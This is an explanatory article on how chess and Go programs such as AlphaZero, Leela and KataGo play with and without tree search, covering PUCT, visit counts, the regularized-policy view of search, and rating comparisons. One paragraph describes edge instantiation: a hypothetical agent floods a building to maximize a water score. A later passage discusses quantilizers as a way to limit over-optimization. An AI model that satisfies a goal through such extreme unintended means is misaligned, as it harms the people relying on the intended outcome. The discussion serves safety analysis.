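# Playing with and without search: raw policy networks and tree search in chess and Go

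## How one network can play with or without search

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo are programs that play board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible future positions. DeepMind published AlphaZero in 2017 and used the same method to train it for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess program with the same design. KataGo is an open-source program for Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more of it than the opponent. Each program can also play without search, using only its network. The network assigns a probability to every legal move, and the program plays the most probable one. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can therefore be used with or without search, and the two approaches do not always choose the same move.

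When one side can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing a piece, Leela's network, playing alone, sometimes chooses a quiet, safe move instead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 chess puzzles that the network gets wrong even though the right move shows up partway through its layers. Nearly a quarter of them are mates in two. In such puzzles, a search guided by the network concentrates almost entirely on the winning move.

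### The two heads

Both players start from the same computation. The network passes the position through a stack of shared layers, which feed two separate outputs, or heads. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play*, write this as

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position, $\theta$ the weights, $\mathbf{p}$ a list of move probabilities and $v$ a single number.

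The policy head produces $\mathbf{p}$, a list of move probabilities. In Go the list has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. In a search these probabilities are called priors, because they come before any looking ahead. A program that chooses moves directly from the list, without search, is playing the raw policy.

The value head produces $v$, an estimate of the expected result for the player whose turn it is. AlphaZero scores a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. The newer Leela networks described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

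The value head evaluates positions, but a program can also use it to choose a move by evaluating the position after each candidate move and comparing the results. This choice may differ from the policy head's. In 97.0% of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy head's choice. So the weights usually contained enough information to correct the mistake, but a single pass through the policy head did not use it.

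### One visit of the search

Some positions are hard to judge without looking a few moves ahead. In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) gives the example of the "Greek gift", a well-known attack in which White sacrifices a bishop to draw the enemy king into the open. Before the sacrifice, material is equal and White has perhaps a little more space, so a static judgment gives White a small edge. But following the moves shows that every line ends in checkmate or in White winning material.

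No program can follow every line to the end. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and games of about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and games of about 150 moves. That makes roughly $10^{123}$ possible sequences in chess and $10^{360}$ in Go, so the search has to be selective. The policy head's priors narrow the choice of moves, and the value head's estimates let the search stop long before the game is over.

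Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of positions connected by moves, starting from the current position. For each move, the program stores its prior, its number of visits, and the average value found on those visits. Each visit is a trip down the tree and back, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into four phases.

In the first step, selection, the program starts at the root and picks moves by a fixed rule until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Expansion adds that position to the tree. In evaluation, the network runs once on the new position. Its policy head supplies priors for the possible moves, and its value head estimates the result. Backing up carries this estimate along the path to the root. The program adds one visit to each move on the path and includes the estimate in that move's average, switching the sign at alternate moves because what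 is good for one player is bad for the other.

AlphaZero's search uses the network's estimate to evaluate positions, except when it reaches a finished game, such as a checkmate. It then uses the actual result under the rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

The selection rule is PUCT. For AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came just before AlphaZero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, had the search pick the move with the highest value of

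$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $a$ is the move under comparison.
- $Q(a)$ is the average value of the visits that have passed through $a$.
- $P(a)$ is the prior of $a$.
- $N(a)$ is the number of visits through $a$ so far, and $N$ is the total for all moves from the same position.
- $c$ is a constant that sets how much the second term matters. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, uses 1.1 for KataGo.

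The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and shrinks as a move is visited more.

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A with a prior of 0.9 and B with a prior of 0.1, and values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). After 100 visits, A has received 90 and B 10. If both average 0.50, then with $c = 1.1$ their scores are nearly equal, at 0.609 for A and 0.600 for B. As Wu notes, when all moves look equally good, the formula spreads visits roughly in proportion to the priors.

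Now suppose that B averages 0.60. Its score rises to 0.70 and, if the averages hold, the next 37 visits all go to B. B still has fewer visits than A until the search has made about 300 visits in all.

That matters because the program chooses its move by visit counts and not by average value. A high average may rest on three lucky evaluations, whereas a high count means that the move kept winning the comparison as evidence came in. In the example, a search that stops at 200 visits plays A and one that stops at 400 plays B. The general form of the rule gives each move at the root a probability of

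$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

where $b$ runs over all legal moves and $\tau$, the temperature, controls the amount of randomness. With $\tau = 1$, moves with 60, 30 and 10 visits get probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the most-visited move gets everything, and this is the usual setting when a program plays to win.

In a real game, the preferred move can change more than once as the search tree grows. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues trace one AlphaZero search, from a game against the chess program Stockfish, at stages between a hundred and a million visits. The search explores pushing one pawn along the way, but AlphaZero pushes the pawn next to it.

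### The self-play loop

In self-play training the weights begin at random values, so at first both heads output noise. The program plays both sides of every game and runs a search before each move. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 visits per move and played 4.9 million games in its first three-day run. Every position goes into a store with two labels: $\pi$, the distribution of visits that the search produced there, and $z$, the eventual result of the game. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

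$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes the value head for mispredicting the game's result. The second penalizes the policy head for giving low probability to moves that the search visited often. The third, scaled by a small constant $\lambda$, discourages large weights. The search then uses the updated network to play new games, and the cycle repeats. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the improvement from each round as small.

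The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the policy that guides it, so its visit counts are a better training target than the policy's current output. A policy that learns to predict those counts then guides the next search better. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) similarly describes KataGo's policy head as learning to mimic the outcome of the tree search.

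The policy can learn from the search only if their move choices differ often enough. Wu observes that small searches seldom depart far from the prior, so the policy has little to learn from them. KataGo's main training run therefore used a full search on a quarter of all turns, with 600 visits at first and 1,000 later. The other turns used a fast search of 100 to 200 visits, and the policy was trained only on the full searches. Like AlphaZero, KataGo also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a quarter of the total weight, so that the search also tries moves the policy rates as unlikely. Most of those moves are bad, so Wu removes the extra visits from the training target to keep the policy from learning to predict the noise.

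The raw policy this training produces is partly a compressed record of past searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game, played Atari video games well even with a single visit per move, which amounts to using the policy alone. They took this to suggest that the raw policy "has learned to internalise the benefits of search". The record is only partial because one network of fixed size has to approximate the results of many millions of separate searches, which it can do only by generalizing. The missed mates in two show where generalization can fail. The search's visit counts would have been a nearly perfect label in those positions, but the network's output still differs from them.

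### Training data and search are separate choices

Imitation training, an alternative to self-play, teaches a policy network to predict the moves that players made in recorded games, usually human ones. A network trained either way can play with or without search, which gives four combinations.

| | Plays without search | Plays with search |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | Maia | AlphaGo (2016), in part |
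| Trained by self-play | Leela's raw policy | Full KataGo |

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presents the chess program Maia as a predictor of human moves. Maia uses Leela's network design, learns from games between people on the website Lichess, and picks its move from the policy head alone.

AlphaGo is only partly an example of a human-trained network playing with search. The policy network that supplied its search priors learned from 30 million positions in human games, but its value network learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues tested a purer case as a control experiment for AlphaGo Zero, training the same network design on human games and letting it play with the same kind of search. The self-play version was beating it within 24 hours of training, though the human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. That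 experiment changes only the training data, while comparing Leela's raw policy with full Leela changes only the search. Comparing Maia with full Leela changes both, so the result can't be attributed to either one alone.

Monroe and colleagues show this separation in training. They use the same architecture for Maia-3, which learns from human games and plays without search, and for new Leela networks, which learn from the visit counts of self-play searches.

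A policy that plays better without search can be less useful within one. While building AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues took a policy trained on human games and improved a copy of it through self-play. Without search, the improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, but the original worked better inside the search. They guessed that this was because people spread their choices over several promising moves, which gives the search alternatives to examine, whereas the improved policy had narrowed to a single best move.

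"Without search" in the table refers only to how the program plays. Leela's raw policy does not search during a game, but its training targets came from searches. Maia was trained without search, so the two programs in the left-hand column differ in more than whether they learned from humans or from a machine.

One concern among people who study risks from advanced AI is edge instantiation, the tendency of a strong optimizer to satisfy a stated goal with an extreme option that its designers did not intend. The entry *edge instantiation* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes an agent told to fill a cauldron. Its designers have about four buckets of water in mind, but they wrote a score that rises with the amount of water, so the agent floods the building. How far the concern applies to systems that learn their behaviour is disputed. Board-game programs allow a comparison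 that is hard to get elsewhere, because the amount of search can vary while the weights stay the same. The raw policy plays moves that training made probable, while search favours moves that the value head rates highly, though the priors still restrain it. If maximizing an imperfect estimate leads to strange extremes, the player with search is the more natural place to look for them. The raw policy can also go wrong, as it does in the mates in two, where search corrects it.

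## How search moves play away from the policy's first choice

The priors restrain the search, and the restraint weakens as visits accumulate. For some years nobody could say exactly how strong it was, because AlphaZero's designers seem to have arrived at the PUCT rule by experiment. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) describes PUCT as an empirical rule that was justified only later. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) provided that justification by showing that the visit counts approximate the distribution over moves that maximizes estimated value minus a penalty for straying from the prior.

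### What the visit counts approximate

In symbols, the search approximates the distribution $y$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y)$$

Here $y(a)$ is the weight on move $a$, $P(a)$ is its prior, and $q(a)$ is the average value the search has recorded for it. The first sum is therefore the estimated value of drawing a move at random from $y$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

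$$\mathrm{KL}(P, y) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows without limit as $y(a)$ approaches zero for any move with a positive prior. So no such move ever loses all its weight. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of departing from the prior:

$$\lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{k+N}$$

where $N$ is the number of visits made from the position, $k$ the number of legal moves, and $c$ the constant in PUCT. For large $N$ this is close to $c/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times as many visits cut the price to about a tenth.

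The link to PUCT takes a little algebra. Let $\hat{y}(a) = (1+N(a))/(k+N)$ be the share of visits that move $a$ has received so far, with one extra visit credited to every move to avoid dividing by zero. PUCT's score for the move then becomes

$$q(a) + \lambda\,\frac{P(a)}{\hat{y}(a)}$$

This is also the slope of the objective at $\hat{y}$, the rate at which the objective rises when move $a$ gets slightly more weight. PUCT always picks the move with the highest score, so each visit goes to the move whose extra weight raises the objective fastest.

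The climb ends when no move has a steeper slope than any other. All the scores then equal one common number, $\alpha$, and rearranging gives the solution:

$$y(a) = \frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha - q(a)}$$

The number $\alpha$ is larger than the highest $q$ by exactly the amount that makes the weights sum to one. Grill and colleagues prove that if the values don't change during the search, every visit share ends up within $(k-1)/(k+N)$ of this solution. With three moves and 100 visits, that is about two percentage points.

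They also tested a scaled-down MuZero that used the exact solution in place of the visit counts. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, with at most 18 actions, the exact version did far better at 5 visits per move, where whole-number counts are too coarse to approximate the solution well. From about 24 visits the two versions performed similarly, as expected if the counts track the solution. The tests covered Atari games and simulated robots but not board games, which use the same search procedure.

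### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves and $c = 1.25$. The policy strongly favours A, while C has a prior of only 1% and the highest value. Solving for $\alpha$ at each number of visits gives these weights:

| | $\lambda$ | A (value 0.50) | B (value 0.52) | C (value 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 100 visits | 0.121 | 64.6% | 31.6% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 visits | 0.039 | 27.4% | 14.2% | 58.4% |
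| 10,000 visits | 0.012 | 8.7% | 4.5% | 86.7% |

At 100 visits the search's weights are still close to the prior, but by 10,000 they have nearly reversed it. The weights change smoothly, but a program that plays its most-visited move switches abruptly from A to C at about 465 visits. B is better than A but never leads, because C overtakes both before B's small advantage in value can make up for its lower prior.

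The remaining weight on A and B shrinks slowly, and after a million visits they would still share 1.3%. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines, one that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 40%. PUCT never stops playing the worse machine, whose share of the plays falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

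Self-play training repeats this step many times, because the visit shares from one search become the target for the next prior. If the network learned each target exactly and the values stayed fixed, searches of just 100 visits would raise C's prior from 1% to 4%, 12%, 27% and then 45% over four rounds. Real networks learn less exactly, but this compounding may help explain why a raw policy trained on short searches can end up far from where it started. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), on chess without search, points out that the search keeps trying moves with appreciable priors even after another move looks best. A network trained to match those visit counts is penalized heavily if it puts all its probability on one move, so it tends to keep some probability on the others.

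### The wait for unlikely moves

These figures all assume that C's value of 0.60 is known from the start. A real search has no value for C until it visits C, so it uses a default until then. The chess program in Braun (2026), *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, starts an unvisited move at the estimated value of the current position, minus a reduction. Grill and colleagues used a more pessimistic default, the lowest value found anywhere in the tree so far.

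The default strongly affects when PUCT first tries C. If C starts at 0.40, PUCT first tries it after about 230 visits. C then catches up quickly, and the table is a fair guide from there on. If C starts at 0, PUCT doesn't try it until about 1,850 visits, and it doesn't become the most-visited move until about 2,840. In that case, a search that stopped at 1,000 visits would never have examined C, even though the formula gives it 58% of the weight.

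An unvisited move's bonus is $c\,P(a)\sqrt{N}$, so with a default value of 0, the number of visits before the search first tries a move grows roughly with the inverse square of its prior. If C's prior were 0.1%, the search would make more than 170,000 visits before trying it.

During training, random noise in the root priors gives some unlikely moves an early visit. Leela adds no such noise when it plays competitively, according to Sandmann and colleagues. They also report that its self-play searches stop once further visits barely change the distribution at the root. An untried move has no effect on that measure, so a search can stop before the move gets its first visit, and the policy then learns nothing about the move from that position.

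The same delay applies at every position in the tree, and positions below the root have far fewer visits to divide among their moves. If the opponent's best reply has a very low prior, the search may score a move for a long time as though that reply did not exist.

### Estimated values and true ones

As $\lambda$ shrinks, the penalty fades and only the first term of the objective is left. The distribution that maximizes that term puts all its weight on the move with the highest $q$. More search therefore shifts play from the policy's preferences toward the move with the highest *estimated* value. Those estimates come mostly from the value head. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that, in general, doing better by approximate search values does not guarantee doing better by the true ones.

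Suppose C's 0.60 is an error and its true value is 0.45. The table would not change, so a search of 1,000 visits would still play C, even though the raw policy's choice, A, is better.

In practice, more visits also extend the tree below C as they lower $\lambda$, and the deeper search often makes $q(C)$ more accurate. So when an estimate is wrong, extra search leaves the program freer to act on it but also gives it more chances to correct the error. In ordinary chess, the corrections seem to outweigh the added risk by a wide margin. When Braun raised one network's budget from 200 to 1,600 visits per move, its score against a fixed opponent rose from 0.318 to 0.748. The argument implies only that this benefit depends on whether a deeper tree exposes the errors.

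### Softmax and quantilizers

The particular shape of the penalty matters. If the two distributions in the KL term swap places, so that the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(y, P)$, the solution becomes a softmax, a rule that weights options by an exponential of their value:

$$y(a) \propto P(a)\,e^{q(a)/\lambda}$$

A quantilizer, an idea from AI safety research, is meant to get some of the benefit of optimization while staying close to trusted behaviour. It ranks the options by estimated value, keeps only the top fraction $f$, measured by probability under a trusted distribution, and samples from what is left in proportion to that distribution. With the prior as the trusted distribution and $f = 10\%$, the top tenth consists of all of C's 1% and 9 of B's 29 percentage points, so the quantilizer plays B 90% of the time and C 10%.

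In the example, the three rules put these weights on C:

| | 100 visits | 1,000 visits | 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS (exact solution) | 3.9% | 58.4% | 86.7% |
| Softmax, same $\lambda$ | 2.1% | 9.7% | 93.3% |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Softmax shifts weight from A to C later than MCTS does, but more decisively. C's prior is 70 times smaller than A's, and the exponential outweighs this only when C's value exceeds A's by more than about four times $\lambda$. In the MCTS solution, C's weight climbs steeply as soon as $\alpha$ gets close to 0.60. Once the shift has happened, softmax cuts the weight of inferior moves much faster, leaving A with 2.2% at 10,000 visits, compared with 8.7% under MCTS. Frankston and Howard find the softmax formula appealing but suspect that it "probably punishes the least-favored actions too much".

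A quantilizer can make no move more than $1/f$ times as likely as it was under the prior, which here means ten times. If the prior would play some disastrous move once in 10,000 games, the quantilizer plays it at most once in 1,000, however badly the value head misjudges it. MCTS has no such fixed limit. In the example, it has made C 87 times as likely after 10,000 visits, and the figure approaches 100 with more visits.

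The size of an error also doesn't affect a quantilizer's move probabilities, as long as the ranking stays the same. If the value head wrongly gives C 0.99 instead of 0.60, the quantilizer still plays C 10% of the time. At only 100 visits, the same error raises the probability of C from 4% to 75% under the MCTS solution, and from 2% to 35% under the softmax. The drawback is that the quantilizer also plays C only 10% of the time when C really is the winning move.

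### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods start from Grill and colleagues' objective and change one part of it. Frankston and Howard compute the exact solution at every position in the tree, working from the leaves back to the root. Their method allocates visits in proportion to the priors, without adapting to what the search finds, so the network can evaluate positions in large batches. When searching from a single position, it is often more than 40 times as fast as ordinary MCTS. With 256 visits each, it lost to ordinary MCTS at Othello by an average of 4 discs over 64 games. With 512 visits, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and still took less than a tenth of the time.

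This separates a move's weight from its visit count. In the worked example, C would get about 10 of 1,000 visits but close to 60% of the weight, so the decision would depend on about ten evaluations. Under PUCT, C would need more than 500 visits to reach that weight. If the budget is so small that C gets no visits, Frankston and Howard's method gives it no weight.

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, address the problem of thin evidence directly. They build on Gumbel AlphaZero, a 2022 variant that uses the softmax form and loosens the prior's pull as the most-visited move gains visits. The loosening applies to every move in the position, including those with hardly any visits of their own. Oren and colleagues give each move its own setting:

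$$y(a) \propto P(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2(a)}\cdot\frac{A(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

$A(a)$ is the move's estimated advantage over the policy's average, and $\sigma^2(a)$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, which is assumed to be inversely proportional to the move's visits. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the prior, and $\tau^2$ reflects how much advantages vary between moves. Under this rule, a high value has little effect after two or three evaluations but nearly its full effect after thousands of visits. In 9-by-9 Go, the change added 108 Elo over five training runs. The lead grew to 277 Elo when the network also had an extra head to predict each move's value. The derivation assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so the rule offers less protection against a value head that consistently overrates one kind of position.

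Weichart reverses Grill and colleagues' argument. He starts with an exploration bonus that has no prior in it, works out which penalty it implies, and inserts the prior into that penalty. This gives selection rules that explore a move more when the results below it have varied widely. Weichart trained networks on small Atari-style games with 64 visits per move, then had their policy heads play without search. Networks trained with the new rules matched or beat those trained with the standard ones. Where they did better, changing only the search rule had improved the raw policy.

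### How far search departs in real games

In *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) measured how often a long search ends on the raw policy's top move. They used KataGo at 100,000 visits to analyse every position in four complete games, ranging from a famous match of 1846 to an amateur game of 2020. With the strongest of four networks, the search ended on the policy's top move in 588 of 956 positions (62%) and on a different move in the other 38%. Across all the networks and games, the rate of agreement ranged from 53% to 64%.

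Many of those changes probably matter little. Go positions often have several moves of nearly equal value, and switching between two of them counts the same as correcting a blunder. Positions from the same game also resemble each other, so these 956 positions provide less evidence than 956 independent ones would.

Braun's chess results show that the preferred move can still change well into a search. The best move after 600 visits matched the same network's choice after 10,000 in only 72.4% of positions. Braun thinks a network can plausibly learn from positions where search greatly changes the policy's move probabilities, so the final system favored such positions when drawing 70% of its training examples. Braun did not isolate how much this preference added to playing strength. In a separate experiment, Braun let the program search some positions only briefly. These searches stayed close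 to the prior, and the resulting networks were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen calculated the KL divergence between the priors and the visit shares, a measure less sensitive to swaps between equal moves. In the position where AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, the divergence grew with the number of visits after the first few, as expected from a shrinking $\lambda$. The researchers then took one random position from each of 915 games between strong amateurs and compared an early, smaller KataGo network with a later, larger one. The stronger network's priors were closer to the search's visit shares on average, but its largest divergences were more extreme.

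## What the policy can do in a single pass

After a long search, KataGo still chose its policy's top move in roughly six out of ten positions, so the raw policy should play well by itself. DeepMind had evidence of this by 2016. Without any search, the AlphaGo policy network that had improved through self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

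In 2017, DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero's raw network at 3,055 Elo, slightly below the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui. Adding search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185.

### Strength by amount of search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) entered chess networks in a tournament both with and without search. The table gives the ratings from that tournament for AlphaZero and T82, an earlier Leela network. The last row is for the 191-million-parameter Chessformer network, which Monroe and colleagues trained for Leela and rated in a separate tournament. They anchored its ratings to the first tournament through one shared entrant, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others.

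| | Policy head alone | Value head alone | Search, 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela T82 | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela Chessformer | 2,374 | 2,466 | – |

A search of 400 visits adds 566 Elo to T82, which corresponds to an expected score of about 96% against the raw policy.

Playing from the value head alone takes 20 or 30 runs of the network, one for each legal move, and amounts to looking one move ahead. This player ignores the priors and picks the move with the highest estimated value. In ordinary chess it is still 92 to 215 Elo stronger than the raw policy. It also solves more puzzles, 95.9% against 88.6% for T82.

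Braun measured one small network at five budgets, against versions of the engine Stockfish with fixed limits on their own search.

| Visits per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Half of the total gain comes from the first 100 visits. A search that short usually stays close to the prior, so most of that gain probably comes from a minority of positions where the policy's first choice loses a piece or misses a mate within a move or two.

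A stronger policy still helps when the engine searches. Braun trained a smaller network to copy a larger one and then let both search. The copy trailed by 176 Elo at 25 visits each and by 258 at 250 visits, so deeper search widened the gap. Braun cautions that the exact figures may not carry over to other networks. Chessformer's advantage, by contrast, seems to shrink under search. Its raw policy leads that of an older convolutional Leela network by 278 Elo, but the full engine gained only a little over 100 when it switched from that network to Chessformer. Top engines draw many of their games, which compresses rating differences, so the two findings may not conflict.

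*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* puts KataGo's raw policy at about the level of a top-100 European player. With enough search, KataGo is stronger than any human.

All of these raw-policy chess ratings are for programs that always play their most probable move. When Sandmann and colleagues had T82 draw its moves at random according to their probabilities, its rating fell from 2,268 to 1,367, because a small chance of a bad move, repeated over a whole game, is enough to lose most games.

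### Why the ratings mislead

Ruoss and colleagues trained the network with the most widely quoted rating for chess without search, 2,895. It has 270 million parameters and learned from 15.3 billion Stockfish evaluations of moves in positions from 10 million human games. Given a position and a move, it predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. The program tries every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction, so it is more like the value-head player than a raw policy.

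The rating of 2,895 comes from blitz games against people on Lichess, and a human with that rating would probably be a grandmaster. Against other programs on the same site, the network's rating was 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference:

- People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the network is bad at finishing won games.
- Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not share a common scale.
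- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

The program can fail to win a winning position because of its training labels. The researchers scored every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. Several moves can therefore tie for the top score, and the program may switch between plans until it draws or even loses. To fix this, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five score above 99% and Stockfish's own evaluation confirms those scores. So the player that earned the rating relied on a search engine in some winning positions.

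In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski prefer the word "master" to "grandmaster" for raw policy networks in chess. They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where people have hours to think.

Leela's raw policy has a similar spread of ratings. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) cite a Lichess account that played from a Leela policy head alone and reached a blitz rating above 2,600. They think T82 is probably somewhat stronger than the network behind that account. But T82's blitz rating was 2,099 when Sandmann and colleagues put it on Lichess with some randomness in the first five moves. Estimates of the gain from search are therefore easiest to trust when the players with and without search have the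 same weights and face the same opponents.

### Trading training for search

A bigger or longer-trained network should need less search to reach the same strength. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, where two players place tokens on a rhombic board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models of different sizes on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. On the largest board, Jones then varied the search at play time from one node, which is the raw network, to 512 nodes.

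For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player could use about 15 times less compute at play time and keep the same rating. This trade-off held down to a single-node search, the smallest possible.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at play time than in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might arise. Training therefore takes more compute to improve a single move, but its benefit applies to every later move.

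*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a general curve to Jones's ratings for one network size and accurately predicts the effect of larger searches from that of smaller ones. Training always used 64 nodes, so the differences in rating come only from search at play time. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) studies AlphaZero-style players trained on Connect Four and Pentago. Their strength also rose predictably with training compute, at similar rates in both games, but not at the rate implied by Jones's Hex data. The paper suggests that the games or the network designs may explain the difference, so Jones's figure of 15 may not hold for other games or networks either.

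Much of this training compute goes to search. The compute formula in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* multiplies the compute needed to run the network by the number of search simulations per move, and Monroe and colleagues describe generating self-play games as by far the most computationally demanding part of AlphaZero's method. A strong raw policy needs less search during a game because its training already included a great deal of it.

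Hex on a 9-by-9 board is also small enough that Jones's best players matched a program that plays perfectly. In chess, scaling up the network has so far done less to replace search. Ruoss and colleagues' networks rose from 2,025 to 2,259 Elo as they grew from 9 to 136 million parameters, but doubling the size from there added only 40 points. The Stockfish setting that produced their training labels was rated 2,711, and they don't know whether further scaling would close the gap. Better design has helped. Chessformer's policy head outplays their largest network with less than a fiftieth of the computation per move.

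Language models that learn board games can also gain from search. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trained a model to track the board and choose legal moves, then added search in two ways. In external search, a separate program builds the tree and calls the model to guide it. In internal search, the model writes out a search as text before giving its move. Both raised its win rate against strong chess programs. Even without a separate program, internal search is still search during play, because the model runs once for every token it writes.

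### Imitating a search and playing without one

Miłosz and colleagues describe two ways in which training on a search's visit counts falls short of preparing a network for single-pass play.

The training target partly limits how well the policy plays without search. The policy learns to match the spread of search visits over several plausible moves, which helps the next search but is only a noisy guide to which move gives the best winning chances.

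A raw policy also reaches positions that its training hardly covered. Its training games come from players that search, and it makes mistakes that those players would not. Researchers in imitation learning call this problem covariate shift.

Their remedy was to let the Chessformer network play against itself without any search for 2,000 additional training steps, and to train it on the results. After a move $a$ from position $s$ to position $s'$, the program computes an advantage:

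$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - v(s')\big) - v(s)$$

Here $v$ is the value head's expected score, from 0 to 1, for the player whose turn it is. The opponent moves next, so $1 - v(s')$ is the expected score of the player who has just moved. A positive advantage means that the move led to a better position than the value head had expected. Training then makes the move more likely, by adjusting the policy $\pi$ to reduce

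$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P, \pi)$$

where $P$ is the original network's policy and $\beta$ is 0.01 in the main runs. The penalty has the same form as the one that Grill and colleagues identified in MCTS, so it keeps the new policy from giving up on moves to which the original gave real weight.

The researchers compared this method with self-play without a penalty and self-play with an entropy bonus, a standard reward for spreading probability evenly over all legal moves. As a control, they trained the same network only on solutions to puzzles that were not in the tests. They then tested each network on 100,000 Lichess puzzles and on a second set of 20,000 difficult ones, and had the networks play each other without search.

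| | Puzzles solved | Difficult puzzles solved | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.9% | 60.0% | – |
| Self-play with penalty | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Self-play, no penalty | 94.1% | 60.5% | +10 |
| Self-play with entropy bonus | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

With the penalty, the network solved 81% of mates in four, up from 77%. Its playing strength improved only slightly. The best variant gained 17 Elo (±8), and the researchers note that choosing the best of many runs probably inflates that figure. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321.

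The control solved far more puzzles than any other version but lost 730 of its 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift, meaning that the network had trained on a fixed set of outside positions instead of those its own play produces. The nature of puzzles may also matter, since every puzzle contains a winning tactic and a player that looks for one everywhere will often go wrong in a game, where most positions have none.

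Self-play without the penalty had a different side effect: it narrowed the network's choice of opening moves. From the starting position, the original network spreads its probability so widely that about 22,000 four-move sequences (two moves by each side) are needed to cover 95% of it. After training without the penalty, a single sequence held 99.9%. This narrowing did not measurably lower the network's Elo, but a policy that plays only one line stops finding out whether other moves are better.

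Even with the penalty, training mostly promoted winning moves that the network already ranked close to first. In 71% of the positions where the original network chose wrongly, the winning move was its second choice, and training corrected 29% of those. It corrected none of the 390 positions where the original network gave the winning move a probability below 5%. The experiment covered only one network and one run of each variant, and training was short, so longer self-play might correct some of these positions too.

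### Look-ahead inside the pass

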